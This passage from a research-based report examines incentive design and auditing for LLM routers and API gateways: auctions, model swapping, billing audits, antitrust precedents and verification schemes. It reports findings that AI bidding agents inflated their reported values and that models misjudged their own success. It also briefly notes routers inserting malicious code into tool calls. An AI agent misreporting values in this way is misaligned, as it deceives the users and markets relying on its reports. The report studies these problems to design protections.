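| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
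| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models' success rates were within about 5 points of each other, but their predicted rates differed by more than 30 points. Only the two Claude models predicted success on individual tasks better than assigning every task the average success rate would. All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31.

In the auction, each model faced a random price between $0 and $1 and took the job if the price was at least its break-even bid,

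$$b = \frac{\text{token cost} + 2(1-p)}{p},$$

where $p$ is its predicted chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failing. Ignoring the token cost, a model that expects to succeed 93% of the time bids 15 cents. One that expects to succeed 63% of the time bids $1.16, more than the auction ever pays. Gemini therefore won most of its auctions and GPT-5.2 hardly any, although they solved the same share of tasks. GPT-5.2 made 0.6 cents per task, compared with 38.5 cents if it had known which tasks it could solve.

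Fradkin and Krishnan then told each model its past success rate and how far off its earlier predictions had been. The average prediction rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79%, but the average profit hardly changed (8.5 cents before and 8.2 after). The models had learned how good they were in general, but not which tasks they would fail.

A trial with all six models competing for 50 tasks was inconclusive. The market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another, compared with 27 when a single model assigned the work. In the weaker run, Gemini's confident bids won it jobs that other models would have done better.

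The newest of these models are about a year old, and their successors may predict their own performance better. A hosting company could also train a separate predictor on its own records, as Chen and colleagues did for their simulated sellers, instead of asking its model for a prediction. Under EA-RAM, the company would lose money until the predictions were accurate.

Instructions to a bidding agent can also stop an auction from producing honest reports. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies AI models that bid on someone's behalf under a spending limit. The auction used a second-price rule, so honest reports would have been best if there had been no limit. With the limit, reports across five models averaged 1.54 times the true amounts.

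### Misreporting when capacity is scarce

A router can also run short of capacity, such as when thousands of apps want a new model on the day of its release. It must then decide whose requests go first, and the apps gain by exaggerating how much they need the service. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, simulated this problem with agents that buy services from a network of machines. Here the buyers might lie, rather than the candidates, though the same company may be both.

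One version of the market raises prices where demand exceeds capacity. It stops after 15 rounds, and if demand is still too high, it serves the agents that claim to gain the most. The researchers let one agent at a time look for the most profitable false report. When the machines formed a simple tree, agents could gain by lying at 12 of the 20 tested combinations of crowd size and capacity, usually by overstating their values by 10–30%. The share of runs in which an agent could gain by lying rose from 4% at full capacity to 94% at one-tenth capacity.

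The second version uses Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which extend the second-price idea to many items. Each winner pays what the others lose because it takes part. If three apps value a place at 9, 7 and 4 and there are two places, the first two win and each pays 4, because without either one the third app would have a place worth 4 to it. With these payments and the best possible allocation, no agent in the simulation gained by lying.

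Honest reports are the best choice only if the allocation is exactly the best one. Lovén and colleagues tried a layout in which the machines' workloads overlapped, and a fast shortcut for choosing the winners sometimes missed the best allocation. Under the same payment formula, agents could then gain by lying in 13 of the 20 combinations. Even the exact version doesn't protect against groups of agents that lie together or strategies that extend over several rounds.

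The finding matters for any router that handles complicated jobs under time pressure. Computing the exact best choice is easy when a router picks one host for one request, but much harder when it reserves a model, a search tool and a database together for thousands of agents. An operator that takes a shortcut may lose the guarantee that honest reports are each candidate's best choice, without noticing.

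### What incentive-compatible routing requires

| Requirement | Can an operator meet it today? |
|---|---|
| A candidate's own bid affects whether it wins, but not how much it receives | Yes, a second-price rule does this |
| Payment doesn't depend on token counts that only the host can see | Yes for visible text, by recounting it or paying per answer; hidden reasoning still needs an audit if the router pays for it by the token |
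| The evaluator's verdict matches what the customer needs | Mostly for code and mathematics with known answers; only with expert samples for summaries and advice |
| The router fixes the evaluation rule before bidding and keeps to it | Yes, by contract, although candidates also need a way to check |
| The router knows what a good answer is worth | Partly, if customers state a value for each kind of request |
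| Candidates can predict their own success and costs | Partly; the models in *MarketBench* did it badly, but hosts can train predictors on their records |
| The router can collect money after a bad answer | Yes from hosts that leave a deposit; hardly from anonymous tool makers |
| Several independent candidates could do the job | Yes for popular open models with dozens of hosts; often not for closed models |
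| The router finds the best allocation when capacity is short | Yes for single requests; not reliably for jobs that need several services at once |
| Candidates can't gain by colluding | No, although an operator can look for rivals that take turns bidding |
| Honesty remains the best choice over many rounds | Not known; existing proofs cover single rounds or cautious bidders |

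## Checking the router's own incentives

Candidates respond to the rule a router applies, which may differ from the one in its documentation. If a host finds that offering the router a discount brings more traffic than fixing a parser, it will offer the discount. Honest routing therefore also requires the operator to follow its stated rule, and the operator may have reasons not to.

### What can pull a router away from its rule

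An aggregator that takes a percentage of customers' spending earns more when they spend more. With a 5% fee, it earns 5 cents on a million tokens from a host that charges $1 and 10 cents from one that charges $2. Competition for customers can outweigh this incentive. OpenRouter's default routing rule favors hosts with low prices, and Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* estimates that the company's revenue per token has fallen about 60% as developers moved work to cheap open models.

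Volume discounts are harder for customers to notice, because they would have to see the router's contract with the host. Suppose a host refunds 10% of a router's monthly bill once the bill reaches $1 million. If the bill is $990,000 on the last day of the month, sending the host another $10,000 of business earns the router a $100,000 refund, so the router has a strong reason to favor that host even if a rival is faster.

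A router may also own a candidate, or belong to a company that sells things to candidates. PYMNTS's *Stripe Doubles Down on AI With OpenRouter Deal* (2026) noted that Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter would pair routing with the billing business Stripe got from Metronome. A host that buys Stripe's billing software could then be worth more to Stripe than one that doesn't. Hosts could also pay for a better position. These are forecasts, and there is no public evidence that OpenRouter has biased its routing for any of these reasons.

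The conflict of interest is simplest when a company routes among its own models. A customer with a flat subscription pays the same whichever model answers, so the company saves money by using a cheaper one.

### When the provider's best route isn't the user's

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyzes this conflict as a game. A provider has a standard model and a reasoning model that is slower, more expensive and more accurate. The provider decides which model gets a task first and, if it starts with the standard model, how often to send a failed task to the reasoning model. After each failure, the user tries again or gives up.

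A success is worth $V$ to the user. Each attempt with model $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, costs the user $t_i$ in waiting and costs the provider $c_i$. If the user gives up, the provider loses $P$, because the user may cancel the subscription. The user's average gain from one attempt is

$$\xi_i = Vp_i - t_i.$$

If this is positive for both models, the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes $1/p_i$ attempts on average. The provider therefore picks the model with the lower $c_i/p_i$, while the user would prefer the one with the lower $t_i/p_i$. In an invented example, a success is worth $1.

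| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost per attempt | 2 cents | 12 cents |
| User's cost of waiting per attempt | 10 cents | 16 cents |
| Chance of success | 25% | 80% |
| Provider's average cost until success | 8 cents | 15 cents |
| User's average cost of waiting until success | 40 cents | 20 cents |

The provider uses the standard model and saves 7 cents per task, while the user loses an extra 20 cents' worth of time.

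Moving failed tasks up to the reasoning model doesn't always help the user. Suppose a success is worth only 30 cents. An attempt with the standard model then loses the user 2.5 cents on average, and the user will keep trying only if the provider moves up at least 20% of failures. The provider moves up exactly 20% if losing the user would cost it more than 11.5 cents, and otherwise none. Either way, the user loses 2.5 cents on average, but would have gained 10 cents if the task had gone straight to the reasoning model. Mahmood's game requires the user to make the first attempt, though a real user who foresaw this loss wouldn't.

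A provider can gain by slowing its models down. In the $1 example, a user who keeps trying costs the provider 8 cents per task. If the provider makes both models so slow that another attempt isn't worth the wait, the user gives up after one failure. The provider's average cost with the standard model is then $2 + 0.75P$ cents per task, or 5 cents if $P$ is 4 cents, and three quarters of the tasks go unfinished. Mahmood proves that such slowing never raises the provider's costs when $P$ is at most the smaller $c_i/p_i$, which is 8 cents here.

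The game has only one provider, and its user knows the routing policy and the success rates. Real users know less, but they can also switch to a rival, which makes losing them more expensive. The result also depends on the flat fee. An aggregator that takes a percentage earns more from whichever route costs the customer more in total, including retries. Mahmood doesn't claim that any company has slowed a model for this reason, and slow answers may just be caused by busy machines. One protection Mahmood suggests is letting users choose the model themselves, as OpenRouter does.

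### An audit of ten gateways

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, checked whether customers who name a model get that model. They built a tool called GateScope and used it on ten commercial gateways, another name for aggregators. Using answers collected from the developers' own services, they trained the tool to recognize 24 models by features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. They then sent each gateway 55 questions, five times each, for every model they tested.

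| Measure | Developer's own service | Gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recognized as GPT-4o | 98% | 47–95% |
| Answers recognized as GPT-5 | 97% | 13–97% |
| Answers recognized as Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 55–96% |
| Answers recognized as Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 58–97% |
| GPT-4o conversations that passed the final memory check | 5 of 5 | 2 to 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o charges above the published price | None | None at eight; 7.6% and 62.8% at the others |

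At three gateways, the tool recognized fewer than half of the supposed GPT-5 answers as GPT-5's. The gateway with the lowest figure, 13%, also had the most erratic response times for GPT-4o. The memory check was part of a 25-turn conversation in which the user stated a preference, changed it midway and asked about it at the end. A gateway could fail this check by switching models or by dropping old messages to save tokens.

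The billing test was lenient, since it compared each gateway's charges with its own token counts multiplied by its own published prices. One gateway charged $10.14 for roughly the same work that cost $2.27 at OpenAI, and passed because it had published those prices. Another passed even though it reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's service did.

Lin and colleagues did not name the gateways or determine the causes. Hidden instructions or different settings can change answers enough to cause errors in the tool's results, and a gateway may itself have bought from a dishonest supplier. Those explanations seem unlikely to account for a figure of 13% when other gateways reached 97%, but the audit can't show who made the switch or why. It also can't show how a router chooses when the customer leaves the choice to it.

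Some intermediaries tamper with a model's output, which is worse than swapping models. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes a study in which 1 of 28 paid routers and 8 of 400 free ones put malicious code into tool calls.

### When an auctioneer will follow its own rules

GateScope could check a gateway by comparing its answers with the developer's. An outsider can't check a router's auctions this way, because only the router sees all the bids. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies when an auctioneer in that position will keep its word. It calls a deviation from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. For example, a bidder who offers $100 in a second-price auction and pays $99 can't tell whether anyone really bid $99. An auction is credible if the auctioneer never gains from a safe deviation.

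If bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution and only the winner pays, no auction that maximizes the seller's revenue can combine a single sealed bid from each bidder, honest bidding as the best strategy, and credibility. The second-price auction isn't credible. A first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid, is credible but gives bidders a reason to bid less than their true value. An ascending auction takes many rounds, but it rewards honest bidding and is credible because an auctioneer that invents a rival bid may drive away the last real bidder.

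A router buys answers instead of selling paintings, so the lowest bid wins and the router gains by understating the rival's bid. In the earlier example, two hosts bid 1 cent and 4 cents, and the first should win and receive 4 cents. The router could tell the winner that its rival had bid 2 cents, charge the customer 4, and keep the 2-cent difference, and both the winner and the customer would see a plausible price.

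A router that controls the evaluations has another safe deviation, which is to reject good answers so it doesn't have to pay for them. This is why EA-RAM assumes an evaluator fixed in advance. Suppose a host's answers are good 95% of the time and the router pays 20 for each one it accepts. The host expects 5 rejections in 100 tasks. If the router also rejects 3 good answers, it saves 60, and the host sees about 8 rejections. Chance would produce 8 or more about 13% of the time, so the host can't prove that the router cheated.

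Paying each host its own bid would make a fake runner-up pointless, but hosts would then bid above their costs. An auction in which the price falls until one host remains is too slow for individual requests, though an operator could use one to set a month's rates.

Later work gives less reason to trust sealed bids. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) find that even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction isn't credible in their setting, while the ascending auction can be. They also consider deals that benefit the auctioneer and one bidder and that the other bidders can't detect. Undisclosed paid placement would be such a deal, because the losing hosts would see only that they had won less traffic, which would also happen if a rival had improved.

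Akbarpour and Li's main results assume that the auctioneer wants revenue from the auction, but a router that owns a host may accept a worse price to let that host win.

### Google Shopping

Google's promotion of its own comparison-shopping service is the best-documented case of a selector favoring its own product. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), Google began placing the service at or near the top of its European search results in 2008. It exempted the service from its ordinary ranking algorithms, which included criteria that demoted rival services. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four. Traffic to Google's service rose 45-fold in the UK, while traffic to some rivals suddenly fell by 85% there and by up to 92% in Germany.

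Google could therefore have applied its ranking rule perfectly to every site the rule covered and still have favored itself. Anyone judging a router should ask whether the rule is fair and whether the owner's candidates go through the same rule as the others.

The Commission needed a great deal of evidence to prove its case. It used internal documents, about 1.7 billion search queries, traffic records, experiments on how position affects clicks, and questionnaires to several hundred companies. It fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to position and display rival services by the same methods as its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine 16 years after the conduct began, which ended the appeals (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). The court also said that whether a dominant company breaks the law by favoring its own products depends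 on the circumstances.

The Digital Markets Act is stricter. It forbids designated platforms, called gatekeepers, from ranking their own services more favorably than similar ones from other companies. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million under this rule, in a case separate from its inquiry into the spam policy. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (European Commission, 2026) covers flights, hotels, sports results and other services as well as shopping. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the decision doesn't cover Google's AI-written answers. Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* reports that Google has begun testing changes, which the Commission called substantial progress.

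Neither precedent applies directly to a router unless its operator is dominant or a gatekeeper. But the Commission's methods would work well for routers, especially comparing candidates' traffic before and after a rule change.

### OpenRouter's promise

When OpenRouter announced its sale to Stripe, it promised to keep treating every model equally, a commitment that "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company". It extended the promise to related services such as web search, and said that only the user's interest would determine routing.

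Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, gives a reason to believe it: under Stripe, OpenRouter can concentrate on customer relationships instead of the margin on each request. But the sale gave OpenRouter an owner that does other business with the candidates.

The promise is hard to test as worded because outsiders don't know how much speed a user would trade for a lower price. A testable version is that two hosts with the same price, speed and failure rates get the same traffic, whether or not they buy anything from Stripe. In 10,000 independent draws between them, each host should win between 4,900 and 5,100 of them about 95% of the time. If Stripe's customer won 5,400, luck would not explain it.

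A customer could try this by starting a new conversation for each request, so that caching doesn't affect the choice of host, and recording which host answers. But the customer couldn't see OpenRouter's estimates of how much load each host can take, which also affect the draw. OpenRouter could settle the matter by releasing the odds and the measurements behind them.

OpenRouter described its rebuilt routing rule about two weeks before Stripe completed the purchase, so a shift in traffic that autumn could come from the new rule or the sale. This makes a comparison of traffic before and after the sale less informative. Comparing hosts that do business with Stripe to similar hosts that don't would help separate the two effects.

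The automatic choice of model needs its own check. OpenRouter decides which models are in the pool, and a model outside it gets no automatic traffic, even if selection within the pool is fair. Written admission criteria and a record of rejected models would be useful evidence of how it makes that decision.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Traffic that doesn't fit the rule | Favoritism hidden in private measurements |
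| Logs open to an auditor | Individual choices that break the rule | False measurements in the log |
| Appeals | Mistakes about one candidate | Small biases that affect many candidates |
| Outside evaluators | False rejections of good answers | Evaluators who depend on the router for work |
| Cryptographic proofs | Choices that the committed rule doesn't allow | A bad rule, or a router and host that collude |

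Logs are the most useful evidence for an auditor. For each request, the log should list the eligible hosts, their measurements, their odds of being chosen, the random draw, the winner and what the router earned. It doesn't need to include the customer's text. If a router breaks its rule on 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The auditor should also measure some hosts independently, in case the router has recorded a rival as slower than it is.

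An appeal helps a host flagged by a faulty test, such as one whose software leaves out a space. The operator has to tell the host which measurement caused the demotion, and someone who didn't make the decision should review it. Outside evaluators can prevent false rejections by sending each verdict to the router and the host at the same time.

Cryptography makes it possible to check a router's rule while keeping the rule secret. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the router publishes a commitment, a coded value that ties it to its private routing data without revealing them. An independent auditor inspects the data and endorses the commitment. For each answer, the router then proves that it chose an eligible model and that it changed the request only in permitted ways, and the host signs the answer. The two proofs take about 22 and 4 seconds to produce.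 Verification adds about 4 seconds to the customer's wait if the router chooses a model for every message, or 0.11 seconds per message if it chooses once per conversation.

The proof shows only that the model was eligible, so a router could still favor a partner among several eligible models unless it also proved how it made the final choice. The security argument assumes that hosts are honest and don't collude with the router, which is doubtful when one company owns both. The auditor still has to judge whether the rule is any good.

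Other proposals focus on what a router can read or alter. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines existing protections in stages, each meant to benefit adopters immediately. Its prototype works with the open-source router LiteLLM and improves users' privacy at what the proposal calls acceptable overhead. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) runs the router inside attested hardware, without needing the model providers' cooperation. These protections don't show that the router sent a message to the right host. Attested code could show that only if it included the selection rule and somebody checked both the rule and the measurements fed into it.

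### What to publish and what to keep secret

If a router publishes its selection formula, candidates learn what to game, but keeping the formula secret may not protect it for long. The students in the ranking contests learned to imitate the winners without ever seeing the formula, and a host can change its price and see the effect on its traffic within minutes. Secrecy also makes it harder for a demoted host to tell whether it lost fairly or the router favored a competitor.

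An operator risks least by disclosing signals that a candidate can improve only by serving users better, such as the total cost of a correct answer, and most by disclosing test questions, the accounts that send them and the testing schedule. It can publish its routing formula, the measurements the formula uses and any payments from candidates, while keeping the tests secret. If hosts would do only enough to clear a published cutoff, the operator can instead let traffic change gradually with the signal.

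Under OpenRouter's old price formula, anyone could calculate each stable host's share of the traffic from the listed prices. A list of the new rule's inputs without their weights isn't detailed enough for that calculation.

Publishing every bid would expose a router that invented a runner-up bid, but it would also help hosts collude, because each could see whether the others had kept to an agreed price. Akbarpour and Li note that publishing only the final price doesn't rule out cheating, since each losing bidder may believe that someone else's bid set that price. An auditor who sees all the bids can check the price without revealing the bids to competitors.

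An operator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test questions before using them, and the questions themselves after retiring them. Hosts can then check that the operator didn't replace any questions after seeing who had done well, and the operator can use new ones the following month.
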